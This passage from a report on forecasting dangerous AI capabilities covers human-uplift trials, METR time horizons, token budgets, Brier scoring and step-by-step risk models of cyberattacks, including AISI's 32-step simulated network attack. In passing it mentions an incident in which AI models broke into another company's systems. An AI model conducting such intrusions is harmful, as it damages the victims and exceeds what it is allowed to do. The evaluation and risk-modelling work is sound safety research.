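Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a standard measure, the success rate of people with AI divided by the success rate of people without it. For the laboratory trial this is 5.2 / 6.6 = 0.79. They also recommend testing the AI alone, to see whether the person contributes anything. The ratio becomes unstable when few people succeed unaided, and if none do, a single success with AI makes it infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues say an infinite ratio calls for the closest scrutiny, but in a small trial it may be due to luck. Version 4 therefore sets a minimum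 success rate instead of a ratio.

Trials also have to be large. Vaccaro and colleagues want a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, for which they suggest a fivefold increase. The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 1.645)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. A rise from 5% to 25% needs about 77 people per group, almost exactly the size of the 2025 trial. A rise from 5% to 10% needs about 715. Laboratory trials are therefore unlikely to settle questions about modest effects.

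By contrast, a laboratory pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), advised against seeking statistical power at all. It argued that regulators do not currently face a single go/no-go decision, so studies should describe how AI changes what people do. This approach is reasonable for learning how AI helps, but it suits a forecaster less well because a capability threshold requires a yes-or-no answer. A trial that records every participant's progress step by step can serve both purposes.

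Because trials take months, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting uplift for new models from their benchmark scores and keeping trials for spot checks. Little data is available for fitting these predictions. Their review lists nine public evaluations of people using AI on harmful tasks, and only five give a ratio.

### What a score belongs to

It is natural to speak of "GPT-5's score", but the number depends on much else. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes this as an equation, which in simplified form is

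score = h(ability; protocol, budget, judge) + error

h stands for one version of one benchmark. The protocol is the prompts and tools, the budget is the computing power allowed per attempt, and the judge is whoever or whatever marks the answers. If any of these changes, the score can change even if the model does not.

The answer to a question about METR's time horizons can depend on which version of the measurement is used. In January 2026 METR replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228. *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that GPT-5's 50% time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. For GPT-5, the answer to "Will any model released by August 2025 have a time horizon of three hours?" is no under the old version and yes under the new one. METR also moved to new testing software, and that change alone lowered o3's estimate on the old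 tasks from 94 minutes to 78, though part of the difference is noise.

The choice of statistics also affects the measurement. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, gives the time horizon at success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is now the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the fitted curve. If h is 2 hours, the 80% time horizon is 30 minutes when β is 1 but only 12 minutes when β is 0.6. The same note describes a fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026, so a question should also name the version of the analysis.

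Human completion times are another source of error. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. In a reanalysis titled *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could shift time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. This favours asking how fast time horizons grow rather than what exact level they reach, as long as the tasks stay the same.

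Changing the tasks also changes the measured growth rate. Costa compared the time horizons of seven systems that METR had measured on both the old and new tasks. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new horizons against the old was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of 1 would mean that the new tasks multiplied every horizon by the same factor and left the growth rate unchanged. At 1.206, a tenfold gap between two models on the old tasks becomes about a sixteenfold gap on the new ones (10^1.206). METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises annual growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. A forecaster who joined old scores to new ones without a correction would see an acceleration that came partly from the change in tasks.

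### An audit of the forecasting evidence

Costa's comparison is part of a wider audit of whether the data needed for common forecasts exist. The audit covers 62 AI systems and the public evidence up to August 12, 2026.

Many forecasts relate ability to training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Costa found a compute estimate for 43 of the systems and a METR time horizon for 26, but both for only seven. All 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had a compute estimate but no time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. The data are therefore thinnest for the newest closed models, which are often the ones forecasters most need to know about.

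Most of the quantitative evidence also comes from one source, METR's time-horizon programme, which produced 52 of the 71 results in the record (73%). These are separate measurements, but they share tasks and methods, so a flaw in the programme could affect all of them. They are therefore not 52 independent confirmations of a trend.

Costa selected this sample himself and warns against reading it as a census. He chose systems partly to relate compute to ability, and the percentages would change with another selection. METR's update log lists open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking, so the complete absence of time horizons for such models in the sample reflects Costa's selection and the test version more than METR's coverage. The slope is based on seven systems, and Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure would take about 31. The direction of the problem seems well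 supported, since METR's own figures show it, but forecasters can't use 1.2 as a constant to convert other scores.

### Computing budgets and elicitation

Evaluators limit how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) an AI agent may use in each attempt. Until late 2025 the limit rarely mattered much, because agents got stuck early. AISI and the security company Irregular then gave newer models far higher limits on cyber tasks. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and each doubling of the limit raised the share solved by roughly the same number of percentage points.

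AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. The number of tokens doubles about 4.6 times between those two points, so the success rate rises by an average of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million tokens could place the model well below a capability threshold that it had already crossed.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much six models gained from inference-compute budgets above the usual published ones. The gains were as uneven as the models' abilities.

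| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

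The software benchmarks already had large budgets, so their small gains are not surprising. HealthBench is more informative because a budget 625 times larger made almost no difference. But on 71 cyber tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. A forecaster therefore can't apply one field's correction to another.

Scores also depend on whether the model gets feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it was not. The feedback in a test should match what would be available in the real hazard. An attacker can often see at once whether a break-in has worked, while a novice in a laboratory may wait days to find out.

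Better tools can change a result even more. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws, then 71% with a new scaffold. They conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on ability but never an upper bound, because someone may always find a better method.

A forecasting question is better if it limits the effort allowed. "Can any model do this, with any amount of effort?" can resolve as yes, but never securely as no, whereas "Will a model succeed in at least half of its attempts, with these tools and 50 million tokens?" can resolve either way. A no to the second question still would not prove that the ability is absent. A question can also specify a cost. Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number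 that succeed. Ten attempts at $10 each with three successes give about $33 per success, which is more useful than a token count for thinking about attackers' budgets.

### Test ceilings

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, evaluators need many tasks that it fails. METR had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so it warned about estimates above 16 hours. Estimates below 16 hours were also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was estimated at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

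That set of tasks was therefore a poor basis for the question "Will the time horizon reach 40 hours by the end of 2027?", since no result could have settled it. The question's rules should say what happens if the estimate passes the reliable range. For example, the answer might count only as "above 16 hours". The rules should also name the successor test and require evaluators to run several of the same models on both tests. Otherwise, readers can mistake a score stuck at the test's ceiling for a slowdown, or a switch to a harder test for a setback.

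Kinniment and colleagues wrote in the title of METR's November 2026 update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In one of the new tasks, according to Newsroom America, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored them and found none useful. Hard, open-ended tasks like this leave far more room for improvement than tests a computer can mark, but their results depend on people's judgment. A forecasting question that uses such a task should therefore specify who the judges are and how disagreements are settled.

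### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is the usual measure for yes-or-no questions. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Take three forecasts:

| Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Happened | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
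| 30% | Did not happen | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| 60% | Did not happen | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| **Average** | | **0.163** |

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% gives 0.25, which is worse because lower scores are better.

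A forecasting score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Bosse and colleagues tested AI forecasters on 1,499 questions, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134. About 29% of the questions resolved as yes, so a forecaster who gave every question a 29% chance of yes would have scored about 0.206.

It takes many questions to tell good forecasters from slightly worse ones. If events have a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% beats one who says 60% by an average Brier score of 0.01 per question, but the gap on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The expected gap reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions. Nobody has 340 settled questions about dangerous capabilities, so one success or failure is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill.

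Forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to score. Suppose one person gives an epidemic a 0.3% chance this year and another gives it 1.5%. If none occurs, their scores differ by about 0.0002. The practical remedy is to attach forecasts of rare harm to questions that will have answers within a year or two, such as version 4. Someone forecasting a date can give a probability for each of several deadlines and score each one. Parry and colleagues scored ranges with a rule that rewards forecasts for being both accurate and informative.

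None of this works unless the forecaster writes down enough beforehand. Costa lists what a forecast should disclose, and McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a similar checklist for companies that report biological and chemical tests. Applied to version 4, the record might look like this:

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Full wording and fine print, saved before any results |
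| Forecast | 20% that a qualifying trial appears; 50% that it meets the bar if it does; date of forecast |
| Test | The three core tasks of 2025, with any changes listed |
| Models and elicitation | Exact versions, safeguards, tools, training given to participants, spending limit |
| Judges | Who assessed the samples, what they knew, and how often they agreed |
| Comparison | Size and experience of the internet-only group, and what its members could use |
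| Evidence | Results behind the forecast, marking those that share a source |
| Revision | What finding would change the forecast, and by how much |

When the trial is published, the forecaster fills in the names of the models and judges but does not change the question or the original probabilities. They add later forecasts as new entries with their own dates.

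## Breaking a hazard into steps and finding the one that limits it

Few people can directly guess the success rate of a whole cyberattack. Engineers who study rare accidents have the same difficulty, so they split the accident into smaller events. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces this method to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study. That study used fault trees, which start from a disaster and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and event trees, which start from one failure and follow what could happen next. A forecaster can use similar trees to estimate an attacker's chance of success.

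### Multiplying the steps

In the simplest model, the activity requires every step, and success at one step has no bearing on success at the next. The overall success rate is then the product of the step rates:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Take an abstract activity with five steps:

| Change | Step rates | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 12% |
| First four steps improve to 0.99 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.2 | 19% |
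| Only the last step improves, to 0.8 | 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 49% |
| A person does the last step at 0.9 | 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 55% |

The last of the five steps is the limiting one. The model succeeds at it 20% of the time, so improving the other four cannot raise overall success above 20%. Raising a step's success rate from p to 100% multiplies overall success by 1/p, which is 5 for the last step and only 1.05 for the first.

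Evaluators can therefore concentrate on the steps with low success rates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation SaferAI, did not ask experts about any step that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time without AI, since raising that rate to 100% would increase overall success by less than a fifth.

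A step can also limit an attack because of its cost. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, describes a Google DeepMind approach that drew on more than 12,000 real incidents. Experts identified "bottlenecks", meaning any step that takes at least 10% of an attack's resources, and the researchers measured how much AI reduced the cost. The two definitions can pick out different steps, since a step that fails nine times in ten is not much of an obstacle if each attempt costs a few cents.

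*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) describes a similar model of production, in which a mistake in any of several tasks can spoil the result. It is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The value of improving one task depends on how well people do the others. Raising the success rate of the last step in the example from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 37 percentage points to overall success, but it would add less than 4 if the first four rates were 0.5 each. The same improvement in AI could therefore lead to many more additional successful attacks among capable attackers than among the same number of beginners.

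The encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory* explains that Kremer's model also assumes several low-skill workers cannot replace one high-skill worker. This is often untrue of attackers, who may make up for low skill by trying many times.

### Relaxing the assumptions

**Retries.** If each attempt at a step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Three attempts at the last step raise its success rate from 20% to 49% and overall success from 12% to 30%. Ten attempts raise overall success to 55%, the same as having a person who succeeds 90% of the time do the step. Retrying is usually easy on a computer, unless a failure alerts the defender. In a laboratory, each attempt may take days and use up materials.

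But attempts are rarely independent. A 20% success rate could mean that a method works one time in five on every target, or that it always works on a fifth of targets and never on the rest. In the second case, trying again on the same target achieves nothing. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis of METR's data on AI systems' repeated attempts at the same tasks. In 83% of cases, a system's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Retries therefore help less than the formula implies, especially for an attacker who needs to break into one particular network.

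**Alternative routes.** Suppose a second method for the last step works 50% of the time. Murray and colleagues distinguish three cases:

| Rule | Last step | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| AND: the attacker needs both methods | 10% | 6% |
| CHOICE: either is enough, but the attacker can try only one and picks the better | 50% | 31% |
| OR: either is enough, and the attacker can try both | 60% | 37% |

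*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the OR rule for network entry because an attacker can get in either by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. A forecaster who tests only one route will underestimate the danger.

Overall success depends on whether the steps fail on the same targets. If two steps each succeed on half of all targets, and independently of each other, both succeed on 25% of targets. Both succeed on 50% if they work on the same half, and on none if they work on opposite halves. In the five-step example, overall success could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, depending on how the failures are correlated.

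The product is still exact if each rate is conditional, that is, the chance of completing a step given that all earlier steps succeeded. Experts should estimate this conditional rate, and evaluators should try to measure it. Testing each step from a fresh start measures a different rate, and Zhao's experiments show that the difference can be large.

Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 100 chains of simple calculations and ran each chain eight times at each of two lengths. When the task had 24 steps, the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs (87%). When the same task continued to 48 steps, it got the first 24 right in 573 runs (72%). Squaring 87% predicts a 76% success rate for all 48 steps, but the model was already below that after 24. For a second small model, gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task grew to 96. The longer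 lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause of the loss. Models used in real attacks are far stronger, so the effect may differ in size, but success rates measured on separate steps could well overstate how often a model would complete those steps within a longer task.

A person can help a model past its weak step only if they are better at that step than the model is. Participants in the novice laboratory trial often were not, because they lacked the same practical skills that the models could not supply. Another AI system can also help. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that used the progress a different model had already made against a target. Evaluators who test models one at a time would miss what the models can do together. In the earlier two-model example, if Model B did the first three steps and Model A did the error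 correction, they would succeed 51% of the time, more than twice as often as either could alone.

A forecast that breaks a hazard into steps can leave out the skill of putting them together. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models commonly do well on single tasks but fail when they have to sequence them or recover from their own errors. AISI found that one open-weight model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, but only about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. If a model can put the steps together only half the time and the forecaster leaves this out, the estimate will be twice as high as it should be. Including a step that attackers can skip makes the estimate too low.

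### Long tasks as chains of steps

The product model could also explain time horizons. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a person. A long task is then a chain of short ones that must all succeed, so doubling the length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

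Ord's model predicts that the 80% time horizon is about a third of the 50% time horizon. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind. A new analysis of METR's data used a curve with an extra parameter, k, that lets the failure rate change during the task. A value of 1 means a constant rate, and a value below 1 means that the rate falls. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The difference is large for long tasks:

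| Task length compared with the 50% time horizon | One quarter | Equal | Double | Four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, constant failure rate (k = 1) | 84% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| Success rate, falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | 74% | 50% | 35% | 20% |

For a task four times as long as the horizon, the simpler model gives a chance of success less than a third of the newer curve's.

The curve does not establish that agents become more reliable as they get further into a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate per hour of work, and half are hard, with a 10% rate. Average success is then 50% on one-hour tasks and 41% on two-hour tasks, whereas squaring the one-hour average would give 25%. The overall failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper, and Zhao proves that curves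 like those fitted to METR's data are compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or even rises within each task.

For a particular hazard, a forecaster should run the whole chain of steps and record where each attempt stops, rather than choose one of these curves and read off an answer.

### A 32-step simulated attack

AISI has built a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full control. It estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version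 of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, the completion rate would be p³², where p is the success rate per step. Three completions in ten would mean a p of about 96.3% (0.3^(1/32)), and six in ten would mean about 98.4%. A gain of about two percentage points per step would double the completion rate because it would cut the failure rate per step by more than half, from 3.7% to 1.6%.

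These estimates are rough. The exact 95% confidence interval for the completion rate runs from 7% to 65% for the first version and from 26% to 88% for the newer one. If the two were equally capable, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead by chance about 18% of the time. A second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of improvement. No model had finished it before, and the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

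The average number of steps provides a separate test. If an attempt ends at the first failure, the expected number of completed steps is p + p² + … + p³². The forecaster can find the value of p that gives the observed average, then see what completion rate it implies:

| Model | Average steps | Fitted per-step rate | Predicted completions | Observed completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 22% | 0 of 10 |
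| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 97.6% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

Both models finished less often than predicted. The shortfall for Opus 4.6 is weak evidence by itself, because a model with a 22% completion rate would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time.

The number of steps completed in failed attempts is more informative. All ten attempts by Opus 4.6 failed, after an average of 16 steps. If every step were equally hard, many attempts would fail early, and the average for failed attempts would be about 12. Whatever the per-step success rate, equally hard steps would produce ten failures with an average this high in only about 1% of sets of ten attempts. The seven failed attempts by Mythos Preview averaged about 18 steps, compared with the roughly 13 expected if every step were equally hard.

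The most likely explanation is that the early steps are easier and a few later ones stop most attempts. The computing budget may also contribute, because AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, while the models were still making progress. The averages aren't enough to separate these explanations or identify the limiting step. They did provide some warning, because Opus 4.6 was getting halfway through in February 2026, two months before any model finished.

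The simulation also leaves out steps a real attacker would face. The model starts with access to the network, no defenders respond, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that gaining access and avoiding detection each succeed half the time. The newer version's 60% would fall to 15%. But an attacker who tried ten similar networks would have about an 80% chance of breaking into at least one, if the attempts were independent.

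The International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, according to TechInformed. The results from April onwards show that this is no longer true for undefended networks. OpenAI's July incident, in which models broke into another company's systems, suggests that AI systems can also attack some real targets successfully.

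### Does jaggedness delay danger?

Some people find jaggedness reassuring because a model with serious weaknesses will fail at any task that requires every skill. Morris and colleagues apply a version of this argument to loss of control. A very jagged system may be a specialist that still depends on people to do what it can't, which arguably makes it less dangerous than a model with more even abilities.

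A counterargument is that attackers can choose activities that suit the model's strengths and use people or other software to cover its weaknesses. Morris and colleagues also point out that a system with superhuman skill in a narrow field but little common sense could cause accidents, because it might pursue a goal without anticipating the consequences.

An invented comparison shows why both arguments can be right. Two models have the same average success rate across five skills:

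| | Even model: 20% on every skill | Uneven model: 60% on one skill, 10% on four |
|---|---|---|
| The activity requires all five skills | 0.03% | 0.006% |
| Any one skill is enough, and the attacker uses the best | 20% | 60% |
| A person does the other four parts at 90% | 13% | 39% |

The uneven model is about five times less likely to succeed alone at an activity that requires every skill, but three times more likely when one skill is enough or a capable person does the rest.

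Much of the disagreement over whether unevenness raises or lowers risk is about what the uneven model is compared with. The table compares models with the same average skill. People who say unevenness lowers risk often seem to hold the best skill constant and lower the others, which can only reduce the danger. People who say it raises risk often seem to hold the weakest skills constant and raise one of the others, which can only add to the danger.

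One reasonable measurement of how long weak spots have delayed a hazard comes from AISI's cyber tests. AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level single tasks before April 2025, and that the first model finished the 32-step attack in April 2026. Difficulty in chaining steps together therefore delayed autonomous attacks on undefended networks by about a year. In AISI's later tests, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest single tasks on every attempt but still failed 4 of 10 attempts at the 32-step attack.

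A year's delay is useful, but it is one case, and defenders could not have known its length in advance. The protection also tends to end abruptly once the weak skill catches up, because the other skills have kept improving in the meantime. A weak spot also offers little protection against skilled attackers who need help with only part of the work. Weak spots will probably cause some delay before AI systems carry out long attacks alone, but they are a poor reason to postpone safeguards against misuse by experts.

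### Attaching numbers to the steps

A chance of success is not yet a measure of harm, which also depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does. The SaferAI studies multiply four factors:

expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The expected damage is $2.5 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by half, the expected damage would rise to about $12.7 million, roughly five times as much, although no single increase looks large.

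Murray and colleagues built nine such models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They took the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and used past incidents to estimate success rates without AI. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a given task on Cybench or on BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws. Forecasters can therefore use new benchmark scores to update the estimates of damage.

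Human experts made the estimates for one of the nine, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The model had ten factors and each benchmark had five tasks, so each expert had about 50 estimates to make. For each one, they gave a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again.

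A simulation combined the answers by drawing thousands of random values from each expert's ranges. Each draw took all its factors from the same expert, which matters because an expert's optimism tends to affect all of their answers. An expert who overrates each of five steps by 20% will overrate the whole attack by a factor of about 2.5.

The experts were not very consistent. One gave an estimate that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure, and another gave the same answer for every benchmark task. Experts far from the group's average should have been less certain, but the correlation between distance from the average and stated uncertainty ranged from 0.08 to 0.8.

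Because this process takes weeks or months, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different experts, to estimate the values in the other eight models. On the ransomware model, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than theirs, and it predicted a much smaller rise in total damage. If the same bias affects the other eight models, their damage estimates are too low.

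In seven of the nine models, AI from late 2025 increased expected damage. No single factor explained most of the increase in every model, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. The two apparent decreases, in espionage and in ransomware against large companies, are doubtful. Claude reasoned that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but it also gave narrower ranges than the original data supported, which lowered the averages. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

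Anterola and colleagues use a similar formula but rely on completions of AISI's 32-step attack as their main measure of cyber capability. Cybench was close to saturated by July 2026, when the best models solved about 93% of it. Their results table is easy to misread because it lists the first Mythos Preview version's average of 22 steps beside the newer version's 6 completions.

They set most of the values themselves as illustrations, without consulting a panel of experts, and took the step rates for one type of attack from SaferAI's ransomware model, so the two studies are not independent. On these assumptions, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release allows to keep the added damage below $1 billion a year. That implies an unrestricted public release would add about $67 billion a year. This figure depends on the assumed values and on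 a starting estimate of $500 billion for annual cybercrime damage, which has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological risk, they concluded that there was too little evidence to support any number.

More elaborate models may not be more accurate. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, favour showing explicitly how one step depends on another. But they note that this requires more estimates, which experts find hard to calibrate well. They also warn that fault trees suit systems whose possible failures engineers can list in advance, which is much harder to do for general-purpose AI.

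The numbers are still useful because other people can check them. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, its builders have to explain why. The assumed link between benchmark scores and step rates most needs checking. Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for social engineering, the deceiving of people that starts many attacks, so they used scores on technical hacking tasks instead. This works only if models that improve at technical hacking also improve at social engineering.

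## Testing whether general scores predict hazardous ones

Testing every step of a hazard is slow and expensive, whereas general benchmark scores are available for almost every new model. Forecasters would save a great deal of work if they could use a general score as a proxy for the hazard tests, much as the SaferAI studies used hacking scores as a proxy for social engineering. In the evidence so far, a general capability index predicts scores on tests of hazardous knowledge fairly well, but with too much error to replace a direct test when a model is close to a capability threshold. There is much less evidence on whether general scores predict performance on long hazardous tasks.

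### Measuring unevenness

Morris and colleagues propose a way to put a number on jaggedness. For each task, the evaluator works out how many standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) the model is above or below the human average:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

A cap, set at 3 in either direction in their example, stops one superhuman skill from dominating the result. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the capped z-scores across all N tasks, where z̄ is their average:

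J = √[ Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² / N ]

J is 0 if the model is equally far above or below people at everything. Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Gemini models and two tests:

| | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Visual reasoning (ARC-AGI-1) | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 64.2% (22.8) | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20, z = 1.99 | 41%, z = −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
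| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25, z = 2.29 | 75%, z = 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the gap between the two z-scores. It fell by about 0.6 because visual reasoning improved much more than mathematics. Morris and colleagues interpret this drop as Gemini becoming smoother. They present the numbers as an illustration of the method, and a different choice of tests could easily reverse the result. The human baselines also differ, with experts used for mathematics and people in general for visual reasoning.

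A model near a test's ceiling also tends to look more even across skills than it is. AIME has 15 questions, so no model can score above z = (15 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 2.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored z = 0.47 in visual reasoning, so its J could not have exceeded (2.50 − 0.47) / 2 = 1.02, however good it was at mathematics. J would therefore have fallen even if the true gap between the two skills had widened.

Hazards can be predictable even when J is high. Suppose that, relative to people, every model is three standard deviations better at mathematics than at visual reasoning. Every model then has a J of 1.5, but a forecaster can predict a new model's visual score exactly from its mathematics score. Predicting one score from another requires comparing models with each other, which J doesn't do because it compares each model with people.

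### Reducing many tests to one number

The simplest comparison is a rank correlation. The forecaster ranks the models on each of two tests and measures how well the rankings agree, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). If there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one test and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on the other, Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

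Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The notes under Epoch's chart reverse these last two figures and list 15 benchmarks instead of 17, so the difference between them deserves little weight. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 means that the model that scores higher on one test also scores higher on the other about 77% of the time.

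Some of these correlations come from as few as five models. A correlation of 0.73 from five models has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.98, so a forecaster may learn almost nothing from a single pair of tests. The median over many pairs is more reliable.

Principal component analysis extends the comparison to many tests at once. The analyst first rescales the scores so that every test has the same average and spread. The first principal component is the weighted sum of these scores that varies most between models. Its share of the total variance shows how much of the difference between models a single number can capture. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variance, and so on.

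If every pair among K tests has the same correlation r, the first component explains (1 + (K − 1)r) / K of the variance. For five tests with a correlation of 0.73, that is 78%. But the first component would explain 20% even if the five tests were uncorrelated, so the percentage is hard to interpret without the number of tests.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explains about half of the variance and gives positive weight to all the main benchmarks. Other studies found larger shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variance for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reports nearly 80% for 77 open models on eight benchmarks. Epoch AI's lower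 share may reflect its wider range of tests, which included video, computer use and a factory-building game. Epoch AI also had to estimate missing scores.

Missing scores are a general problem, because few models take all the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index handles this with a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation as

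expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all three sets of values together, using models scored on several benchmarks to link those benchmarks. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

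The slope matters a lot when predicting a score. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4):

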